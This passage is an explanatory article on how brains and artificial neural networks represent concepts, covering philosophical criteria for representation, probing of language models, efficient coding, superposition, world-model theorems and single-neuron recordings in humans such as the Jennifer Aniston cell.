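# How brains and artificial networks represent concepts, and what their internal activity lets us measure

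## What it means for an inner state to represent something

A representation is an inner state of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. When a person sees a dog, hears one bark or reads the word "dog", their brain activity differs from what a fox or the word "fox" would have produced. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language and image models, hold lists of numbers that differ in a similar way between a text about dogs and a text about foxes. These inner patterns leave out most of the detail of what they stand for. A concept is a person, thing, kind, property or event that a system can treat as the same across different appearances, such as the sight, the sound and the name of a dog. Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers all study how inner patterns represent concepts, but they do not all mean the same thing by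 "represent", which causes a good deal of confusion about what can be established by recording a brain or examining an AI model's internal activity.

### Neurons, vectors and directions

A biological neuron signals mostly by spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size. Because spikes are so similar, researchers usually count them, and the number per second is the cell's firing rate. A neuron in the visual cortex might fire twice a second at rest and thirty times a second when an upright edge appears at one particular spot in view. The philosopher Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that neuroscientists studying single cells have mostly looked for correlations like this one, between firing rate and a kind of stimulus.

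An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero) to produce its activation. Neurons that work side by side at the same stage form a layer, and the list of a layer's activations for one input is an activation vector. A layer of 4,000 neurons gives a point in 4,000-dimensional space. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps one vector for each position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Each of its entries is a sum of many contributions rather than the output of a single neuron, but researchers analyse it like any other activation vector.

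Much of the work on artificial networks reads such vectors along a direction. Take a vector with only three entries, h = (2, 1, 0), and a direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To project h on d, multiply the matching entries and add:

h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0

Because d has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), the result, 2.0, is how far h reaches along d. If texts about dogs tend to give high values on d and other texts low ones, this value works as a score for "dog". The score discards much of the information in h. The vector (0, 2.5, 7) also projects to 2.0, although it is a very different state of the network. If d were (1, 0, 0), the projection would be the activation of the first neuron, so reading one neuron is a special case of reading a direction.

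### Information, use and error

Calling the score a representation of dogs goes beyond that arithmetic. It means claiming that the state carries information about dogs, that the system uses this information, and that the state can be wrong about dogs.

Tree rings, the standard example of natural information, show the limits of information by itself. Natural information is a lawful covariation between one thing and another, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) stresses that such covariation is everywhere in the physical world and needs no mind. Anyone who counts the rings of a stump learns the tree's age, but the tree doesn't use the count. The rings also can't be mistaken. If a drought year left no ring and a forester estimates 79 years instead of 80, the forester has made the error.

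Suppose a cat sees a fox at dusk and runs up a tree, as it does from dogs. A state of its visual system that normally occurs when a dog is near has occurred now. The state carries information, since its occurrence makes a dog more likely, and the cat's movements depend on it, but this time it is wrong. Correlation alone cannot explain why this is an error, because the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a fox in bad light", and it would be a perfectly accurate sign of that. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Shea notes that if a state's content included every condition that ever triggers it, the state could never be false. For the state to be mistaken, something must determine that it is supposed to occur when a dog is near.

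A state can carry information that the system does not use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts their fields' notions of representation into three levels. On the most permissive, any state that depends statistically on X represents X, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that a later stage could plausibly read. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form so tangled that extracting it takes much of the visual system. The strictest usage requires that the state actually affect what happens downstream. The review's example of why the permissive level cannot account for error is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image.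 That person's visual system carries just as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet they reach to the wrong side.

Baker and colleagues decline to say which usage is correct, and the permissive one is fine for some purposes. In machine learning, people routinely call any hidden layer's output a "representation" and do good mathematics with it. But the permissive usage is poorly suited to questions about what a system takes to be true, which require all three claims to hold.

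### Where the standard of correctness comes from

A sun-warmed rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature. On the natural view set out in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), they differ because only the thermometer has the function of showing temperature. People gave it that function. Because nobody gave a function to the cat's visual cortex, philosophers have looked for functions that don't need a designer or reader.

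In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske started from the idea that a signal carries the information that something is a dog only if, given the signal, the probability of a dog is 1. Information of this kind is never false, so to make room for error Dretske added function, which he derived from learning. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary, an inner state C comes to cause a movement M because C indicates some condition F, and from then on C has the function of indicating F. The cat's state, for example, came to trigger climbing because it correlated with dogs. Once the state has this function, it can fail to perform it. The weak step is the learning period, where *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also locates the difficulty. A fox at dusk would also have set off C during learning, so it is unclear why C acquired the function of indicating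 dogs rather than dogs-or-dim-foxes.

Ruth Millikan based her account of representation on history and on how signals are used. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping by earlier hearts led to more hearts. In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), Millikan emphasizes that things can have functions they cannot perform because they were produced under abnormal conditions. To determine what a signal represents, she looked at its consumer, the part of the system (or the other animal) that acts on it. Honeybees watch a returning bee's dance and fly off accordingly; roughly, the dance represents nectar at the place where nectar must be for their flight to succeed. Reliability matters much less on this account. A state that makes a rabbit bolt may be wrong nine times in ten and still mean "predator", since the benefit of one correct alarm outweighs the harm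 of many false ones. The drawback is that representation depends entirely on the past. An exact physical copy of the cat that came together by chance a minute ago would climb the same tree, but by the strict historical standard nothing in its head would represent a dog.

Shea keeps both correlation and function and asks how they fit together. His simple example is a machine that moves along a line until it reaches a charger. One component, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, varies with the charger's location. A third computes the difference, δ = t − r, and a fourth drives the wheels at a speed proportional to δ. When the machine is at 3 and the charger is at 10, δ is 7 and the machine moves quickly. When it reaches 10, δ is 0 and it stops. If a faulty sensor sets r two units too high, the machine stops at 8, and the false value of r explains why.

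Component r may also correlate with the light that falls along the workbench, but that correlation helps explain the machine's arrival only given the further fact that light varies with position. Shea reserves content for correlations that explain performance directly, which he calls unmediated explanatory information. Evolution, learning or the system's own persistence must also have stabilised that performance. On this test, the cells in a frog's eye that respond to small dark things represent nutritious flying objects, because catching food kept the mechanism in existence. Shea accepts that the test does not always settle on a single content. In so simple a machine, t could equally well stand for "the charger" or "a place worth reaching".

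### Criteria for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can test on a language model. In her hypothetical example, BERT, a language model from 2018, judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This can explain the error only if some part of the model represents parts of speech. Harding considers the activation vectors h that a model produces over all the inputs of a task, and a property Z of those inputs, here noun or verb. The vectors represent Z if they carry information about Z, if the model uses that information to perform the task, and if a vector could misrepresent Z for a particular input.

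She measures information in Shannon's sense:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If Z is whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the two are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. The activations can then carry anywhere from 0 bits about Z, if they don't help tell nouns from verbs, to 1 bit, if they settle the question. In practice, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from h, and its success on new inputs puts a lower limit on the information present. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene on the inner state by removing what the vector carries about Z, leaving everything else as it was, and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. Leaving everything else unchanged is the hard part, because one vector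 carries information about many properties at once. On Harding's account, a vector is incorrect when it leads the rest of the model to process the input as if it had a label that it does not have.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies three conditions of this kind to a network small enough to follow by hand, whose task is partly to work out whether two faces show the same expression. One part of the network normally tracks whether the expressions match, and the output depends on that part. When it registers "same" for two different expressions and the network then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to call this a misrepresentation.

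*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding makes her account less general by tying representation to a single task, since the same activations might then represent number in one task and not in the next. It also drops her error condition, arguing that correctness and incorrectness explain nothing by themselves. The objection about tasks seems fair, but the error condition is worth keeping for a practical reason. To predict what a system will do from an inner state, we need to know whether the state follows the world or what the system takes the world to be, and the two differ only when the system is mistaken.

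### Whose code is it?

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), the neuroscientist Romain Brette criticises the habit of saying that neurons "code for" things. An experimenter can show a series of tilted bars, count a neuron's spikes, draw a curve relating angle to firing rate, and then use the curve to infer the angle from the rate. The rest of the brain has neither the curve nor a list of the stimuli. The rate also depends on things the experimenter held fixed, such as contrast, so twenty spikes a second might result from a faint bar at the cell's preferred angle or a high-contrast bar at a somewhat different angle. The code is therefore a feature of the experiment. Brette calls the metaphor "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain", a statement that one response, *Commentary on Brette*, targets.

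This objection is correct when a study finds only a correlation, and it is close to the point about tree rings. Evidence that the brain uses the activity answers part of it. When researchers intervene on area MT, a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion, they change a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. Baker and colleagues count this as a crucial part of the case that MT represents motion, since the monkey's brain, and not only the experimenter, uses the activity as information about motion. But evidence of use does not settle whether the experimenter's label is right. Researchers have known for decades that a structure in the frog's midbrain responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey, yet they still disagree about exactly what it represents. Evidence of use also does not answer Brette's further complaint that spikes are timed events in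 a circuit full of loops, which is poorly described as a chain from stimulus to code to reader.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

How a system spreads its concepts over its units affects what anyone can learn by looking at one of them. In a local code each unit serves one concept. In a distributed code a concept is a pattern over several units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. A code is sparse if few units are active for each item, and a distributed code can be sparse too. Here are four concepts over four units, with 1 for active and 0 for silent:

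| Concept | Local | Distributed, sparser | Distributed, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| fox | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| bridge | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| violin | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 |

Four units are too few to show real sparseness, because two active units are already half the total. With 100 units, a local code can represent 100 concepts, while a code that activates exactly five units has about 75 million possible patterns. Distributed codes also survive damage better. Losing the first unit removes "dog" from the local code but leaves the four patterns in the middle column distinct.

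But distributed codes can be ambiguous when several things are present at once. In the middle column, dog and bridge together switch on all four units, and so do fox and violin, so no downstream process could distinguish the two scenes. The local code avoids this ambiguity because each thing has its own unit.

Single units in a distributed code are also easy to misread. Suppose a researcher records only the second unit of the middle column while presenting a dog, a bridge and a violin. The unit responds only to the dog, so it looks like a dog detector, but it would also respond to a fox. The third unit responds to foxes and bridges, which have nothing obvious in common. To pick out "dog", the researcher has to read a direction across units. Projecting each object's activity onto (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) gives about 1.4 for dog, 0.7 for fox and violin, and 0 for bridge.

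### Which evidence bears on which claim

Recordings of single neurons, such as the human concept cells that fire for one person or place across different pictures, are mainly evidence of information, because the experimenter only presents things and observes the response. The same is true of decoding a concept from a whole pattern of brain activity and of using probes on artificial networks, although success with a very simple decoder also suggests a format that later stages could read. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Baker and colleagues note, a concept that nobody can decode from a brain scan may be present in activity too local or too brief for the scanner to detect. Studies of geometry, which measure how close the patterns for different concepts lie to one another, also provide evidence about information and format. Theory can give reasons to expect one kind of code over another,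 but it cannot show that a particular brain or model has it.

Intervening on an inner state can help show whether the system uses the information in it. In brains, interventions are usually imprecise, since stimulation or damage tends to affect whole regions. Changing the stimulus can sometimes provide part of the evidence. For example, frogs that snap at cardboard cut-outs with the outline and movement of a worm evidently do not depend on the worm's finer features. Newer tools translate a network's activity into statements about what a state contains, and each statement must be tested separately to see whether the network acts on that content.

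Evidence about error is the scarcest because it requires cases where the system makes a mistake. If a cat mistakes a fox for a dog and flees, a researcher can check whether the cat's inner state matches the fox or a dog, or can correct the state and see whether the mistake goes away.

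## Theory: why limited systems compress the world into concepts

A brain or an artificial network with limited resources has to ignore some differences between its inputs. Neurons take up space and spikes use energy, so a brain would need a lot of both to keep a copy of everything that reaches it. The copy would also be of little use. No two views of a dog are exactly alike, so a cat can apply what it learned from one view to the next only if some internal state is the same for both. Researchers who study efficient representation try to work out which differences a system should ignore. They define measures of the resources a code uses and how well it performs, then look for the code that performs best with a given amount of resources.

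### Removing what is predictable

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the early stages of the senses recode their input to remove redundancy, the part of a signal that the rest of it already predicts. In a formula:

redundancy = 1 − H / C

H is the number of bits the cells' activity carries, and C is the most the same cells could carry. Suppose two neighbouring cells in the eye each signal "light" or "dark", both equally common. Together they could carry 2 bits, so C is 2 bits. But neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, and if the cells agree 89% of the time, the second adds only half a bit to the first. H is then 1.5 bits and the redundancy is 25%. If the second cell instead fired only when the two points differed, the pair would carry the same information, but the second cell would fire 11% of the time instead of 50%.

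Sparse firing carries more information per spike but less per time slot. A cell that fires in half of all time slots carries 1 bit per slot, or 2 bits per spike, while a cell that fires in 5% of them carries 0.29 bits per slot, or 5.7 bits per spike. Sparse codes therefore suit a system that must limit its spikes but has plenty of cells, and denser codes suit one that is short of cells.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field built a preference for sparseness into a learning program in 1996. The program learned a set of patterns from which it could rebuild small patches of photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. It minimised

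E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where I(x) is the brightness of the patch at point x, φᵢ(x) is the brightness of the i-th pattern at that point, and aᵢ is how strongly the program uses that pattern. S is a penalty that grows with the size of aᵢ (its absolute value, for instance), and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch and the second is the price of activity. In the vocabulary that machine learning now uses, and that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies to their work, the data are sparse combinations of "atoms" from an overcomplete dictionary, one with more patterns than the data have dimensions.

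Trained on natural scenes, the program learned short edges at particular places and angles, much like the preferred stimuli of cells in the first visual area of the cortex. It had no built-in information about edges, so this is good evidence that economy can shape a code. But edges are much simpler than concepts such as "dog". Both theories also favor codes that preserve the image, whether or not the animal can use what they preserve.

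### Trading accuracy for bits

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory covers codes that lose something on purpose. It defines the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average damage within a limit:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all codes for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D

X is the thing itself and X̂ is the system's version of it. The function d measures the error in a particular version of a particular thing, and D is the maximum average error allowed. I is mutual information, which Harding used to measure how much activations reveal about a property.

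For a yes-or-no event with equal odds, where each wrong answer costs 1, the formula reduces to

R(D) = 1 − H(D), with H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

for D between 0 and 0.5. H(D) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has probability D. A system that tolerates no errors needs 1 bit per answer. If it tolerates errors in 11% of cases, H(0.11) is about 0.5, so half a bit is enough. That is a better bargain than it may look. Someone with 500 bits for 1,000 answers could store half of them exactly and guess the others, which would produce about 250 errors. The best code produces about 110, because it treats long runs of answers together and replaces each run with a similar one from a limited stock. A concept does something comparable when one stored "dog" replaces many slightly different dogs.

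The theory assumes that the probabilities are known and that many events can be collected and encoded together, but an animal facing one fox often can't wait for more events. More importantly, the theory takes the cost function d as given. A cat loses little by mistaking a wolf for a dog but may die if it mistakes one for a rabbit. With a different d, the same animals would fall into different categories.

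In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek replaced the hand-picked cost with a second variable, Y, which stands for whatever the system needs to know. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for an inner state Z that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term is the number of bits that Z keeps about the input X. The second is the number of bits that Z provides about Y, weighted by β. Lower scores are better. Suppose a cat meets dogs, wolves, rabbits and hedgehogs equally often, and Y is whether the animal is dangerous, which is true only of dogs and wolves. An inner state for each species keeps 2 bits about the input and provides 1 bit about danger, for a score of 2 − β. Two states, "dangerous" and "harmless", score 1 − β, and a single state for everything scores 0. Two categories are therefore best if β is above 1, and a single state is best if β is below 1.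 Four categories are never best. If Y were instead whether the animal is edible, or whether it has spines, the best grouping would change.

### Colour names and everyday categories

Colour words offer a good test because the things they refer to can be laid out on a chart. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 colour chips, together with similar data for English. In their model a speaker has a meaning M in mind, which is a spread of probability over similar shades rather than one exact shade. The speaker picks a word W, and the listener tries to infer the colour U. The bottleneck formula becomes

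F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

I(M; W) measures how complex the vocabulary is, and I(W; U) measures how accurately it conveys colour. A single word for all colours would have zero complexity and convey nothing about colour. For each β, the researchers computed the best possible naming system. These systems form a curve that shows the highest accuracy any language can reach at each level of complexity.

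Real languages lie close to the curve, with a β averaging 1.03, so accuracy counts only slightly more than simplicity. To check whether almost any sensible vocabulary would do as well, the team made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its categories around the colour circle, so that the word for red might cover orange. They found that 93% of the real languages did better than all of their variants, and the rest did better than most of theirs. The model also reproduced fuzzy boundaries between categories. As β rises, new categories appear gradually, in roughly the order in which languages are thought to acquire colour terms, and speakers disagree most about the regions where a category is just emerging.

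The model wrongly predicts that yellow should appear as a category very early, whereas languages with few colour terms mostly have words for black, white and red. The set-up is also somewhat circular, because the team used the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. However, they tested the estimate on languages they had left out of it, and when they assumed instead that all colours come up equally often, the average distance from the optimum rose only from 0.18 to 0.24.

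Efficient naming does not seem to require a human brain. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had networks play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' naming systems balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but this depended on the networks exchanging discrete symbols. In the simulations of Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, networks that both learned from earlier networks and communicated arrived at efficient, human-like systems. The result was less clear with learning or communication alone. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the approach to other vocabulary and recovers parts of a proposed order in which languages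 add animal names. These studies are evidence about words, which are more compressed than the inner states behind them, since a speaker who calls two shades "blue" can usually still see the difference.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared inner states more directly, though only on the machine side. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They then extracted vectors for the same words from more than 40 language models and sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. The best layer of a typical model scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating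 models a hundred times its size.

The match was poor within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the correlation between typicality and how close an item's vector was to the vector for its category name was mostly below 0.2 (BERT reached 0.38). The test is narrow, because a model could represent typicality in some way other than closeness to the word "bird".

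The paper's main claim is that language models compress more efficiently than people, who keep more nuance. It scores a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item's vector from the centre of its category)

X is the item, C is its category, and β is set to 1. I(X; C) is the number of bits the category gives about which item it is: eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. But the clustering method, k-means, works by minimising squared distance from the centre, which is the second term of the score, and the score is computed on the models' own vectors. Human categories were bound to look wasteful by this measure, so the result is little evidence about how people compress. Shani and colleagues also found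 no correlation between a model's score and its performance on a broad test of knowledge. The agreement between models and people on category boundaries is a more solid finding.

### More features than neurons

Instead of dropping distinctions, a network can crowd them together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describe superposition as the case in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Its geometry is easiest to see with three features and two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

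w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the strengths of the features. Projecting h onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, h is (1, 0) and the three readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two false readings are interference. Because they are negative, a rectifier, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, leaves (1, 0, 0), which matches the true strengths.

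If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the rectifier gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features show up, but at half strength. If the second feature's strength is only 0.2 while the first stays at 1, the rectified readings are (0.9, 0, 0), so the second feature is lost. If all three are equally active, h is (0, 0), the same as if none were, so no method of reading h could recover them.

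Superposition needs sparsity because features that share dimensions interfere with each other when they are active together. If three features share two neurons and each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 cases out of 10,000. A network that instead gave two features a neuron each and dropped the third would miss that feature in 1 case out of 100. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would coincide in half of all cases. In small networks trained to reproduce their inputs, researchers have found three features arranged as a triangle in two dimensions, along with opposed pairs and pentagons. The networks shared more dimensions among features as the features became sparser.

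The rectifier also matters. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that point in opposite directions along one line. With a rectifier, both can be read almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear reading never explains more than half of the variation in either. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. A neuron that responds to several things doesn't prove superposition either. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Researchers still dispute how much of real neurons' behavior superposition explains.

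Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many neurons, d, a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. If later stages can use any method to read the features, known results show that it is enough for d to grow like k log(m/k). If each feature must be readable by a single projection, which is roughly what a neuron in the next layer can do, d must grow nearly as fast as k², and growth like k² log m is enough.

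The k² arises because interference adds up. With k features active, each can disturb a reading by at most ε/k if the total error is to stay below ε. Random directions in d dimensions have small overlaps, but keeping every overlap among m directions below μ requires d to be around (log m)/μ². Setting μ = ε/k gives k²(log m)/ε². With this construction, about 22,000 neurons are enough for a million features with ten active at once and errors below 0.5. Doubling the number of features adds only about 1,100 neurons, whereas doubling the number active at once quadruples the total. The number of neurons therefore limits how many concepts a network can use at once much more than how many it can represent overall. These neuron counts guarantee the error bound for the worst possible combination of features, and a trained network may need fewer.

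*The Ball and the Box* (2026) also finds that capacity grows exponentially with d/k, but shows that the rate depends on what counts as success and on the neurons' thresholds. For a layer that has to detect combinations of features, changing one threshold can cut the number of features it tolerates from m to the fourth root of m. Taken at face value, that would reduce a million features to about 32.

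If features overlap, so do the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in an artificial setting, and in August 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found it in a trained transformer. Their model has a single layer, and its 4,096 word pieces must influence predictions about the same 4,096 through a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They calculated how strongly each component affects every other through this stream. The strongest direct effect of the word piece "IN" was to make "utions" more likely to be predicted next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only do harm, and it exists because the word pieces share dimensions.

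Other connections mostly outweigh such connections. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. But about half of a random sample also helped on average, so removing interference did not leave a small, readable circuit. Anyone trying to work out which concepts a network connects has to check what a weight does on real inputs as well as how large it is.

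### Must a capable agent model its world?

Compression explains why a system should be selective. A separate argument tries to show that any system that acts well must contain a model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to a system's state so as to minimise the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always gives the same response to the same state, and they called this mapping from states to responses a model.

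That is a very weak sense of "model". If a tank's water level stays constant as long as its valve is shut, whatever the pressure in the pipe, then a regulator that always keeps the valve shut works perfectly but carries no information about the pressure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, noting that the mapping may assign the same action to every state. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since an outcome can be predictably bad.

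Richens and colleagues prove something stronger, about agents that can pursue many different goals. By a world model they mean the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. (The term has no settled meaning, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and others use it for video generators or for representations of the current state alone.) Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities. The agent sees the state completely, has at least two actions and doesn't act at random. For any goal made up of at most n successive steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who can watch its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

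√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a jammed door 30% of the time. An experimenter gives it a choice of two goals for the next 100 pushes, "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times", and its first action shows which one it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than" when k is small and switches to "at most" when k is near 30, so the experimenter can infer the probability without the robot reporting it. In a test with a simulated world of 20 states and 5 actions, this method recovered the probabilities well even from agents that failed completely at some goals, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

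The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the other assumptions and extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. For agents that act partly at random, δ must be below one half.

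The remaining claim is about behaviour. The experimenter builds the model from the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues state that the agent need not use such a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also meet the conditions. Of the three claims that make up a representation, the theorem establishes the one about information but not the one about use. It also leaves no room for error in the relevant sense, because it compares the agent with the true world.

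For prediction, we have a more specific expectation of what a network should represent. Suppose a source emits symbols according to a hidden state. The best predictor keeps a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it after each symbol. If someone picks at random either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90% of the time, the probability that it is the biased coin starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.64 after one head (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)) and 0.76 after two. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the points that can occur form a fractal.

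Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on such sources, recorded the residual stream at every position, and looked for a linear projection of it that matched the beliefs of an ideal predictor. On a source with three hidden states, they found a two-dimensional picture that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The network predicted better when the match was closer. This result goes further than the theorem about agents because it concerns activations as well as behaviour. However, it is still only evidence that the activations contain this information, and it relies on artificial sources whose hidden states the researchers knew in advance, whereas nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary English text.

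None of these theorems determines which concepts a given system holds, or in what form. The theorist chooses the list of states, the cost function and the variable that matters. Mutual information also stays the same if the inner states are relabelled in any reversible way. One agent could use a local code for the places it knows, and another a distributed code. If they always chose the same actions, the theorem about agents would apply equally to both, and a researcher would have to examine their internal activity to tell them apart.

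## Recordings of single neurons in the human brain

Researchers can test whether a brain uses a local code by looking for cells that each represent a single concept. Neuroscientists call such a cell a grandmother cell, a name that began as a joke. Around 1969, the MIT neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who discovered thousands of neurons that responded only to a person's mother, in any pose, photograph or caricature. The surgeon removed these cells from a patient who was obsessed with his mother, and the idea of a mother then meant nothing to him. The surgeon went on to study the cells that responded to grandmothers.

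The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already made a similar proposal in earnest in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967). He suggested that the highest sensory areas contain "gnostic units", cells that each stand for one familiar face, object or voice, and that learning turns uncommitted cells into new gnostic units. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a middle position, that a small number of very selective cells fire together for each perception. Testing these ideas in people requires recording from individual cells while the person is awake, and few medical procedures make that possible.

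### How the recordings are made

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. When scans and scalp recordings don't locate it, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and the patient is monitored in hospital for a few days to a couple of weeks. Many of these electrodes end in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need this region to form new memories of events.

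The electrodes are hollow, so researchers can run fine wires through them. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a bundle of nine wires, each 0.04 mm wide, that extends 3 to 5 mm beyond the electrode's tip. Eight wires record, and the ninth provides a reference signal. Only the patient's clinical needs determine where the electrodes go.

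Each wire picks up spikes from several cells at once. Spikes from different cells differ in shape, depending partly on how the cell lies relative to the wire, so software can sort them into groups. One wire in a patient's left hippocampus recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Sorting them revealed one cell, with 4% of the spikes, that responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and another, with only 1%, that responded to the Taj Mahal. The Taj Mahal response was not visible in the unsorted recording. When the software can't separate neighbouring cells, researchers call the mixed group a multi-unit. Most studies count both single units and multi-units.

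To find out what a cell responds to, researchers start with a screening session in which they show the patient about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, and the patient's own friends and relatives. Each picture appears six times, for a second each time, in random order. The patient presses a key to say whether the picture shows a person. The researchers analyse the data within a few hours and return with more pictures of whatever drew a response.

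### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded 993 units (343 of them single units) from eight patients in 21 sessions. They showed each picture six times and counted each unit's spikes from 0.3 to 1 second after the picture appeared. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count over the six showings was at least two and exceeded its baseline average by five standard deviations. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average each of them responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

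One cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It had no significant response to the other 80 pictures, which included other famous faces, buildings and animals. It also did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, which is odd if the cell detects Jennifer Aniston. To count as significant, a response had to be more than five standard deviations above the cell's baseline average and include at least two spikes. The cell was so quiet at baseline that the first threshold came to less than one spike, so the two-spike minimum was the stricter test.

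A cell in another patient's right hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other pictures of Catwoman. It also fired for the written words "Halle Berry". The words share no shapes with her face, so no simple visual feature explains the whole pattern.

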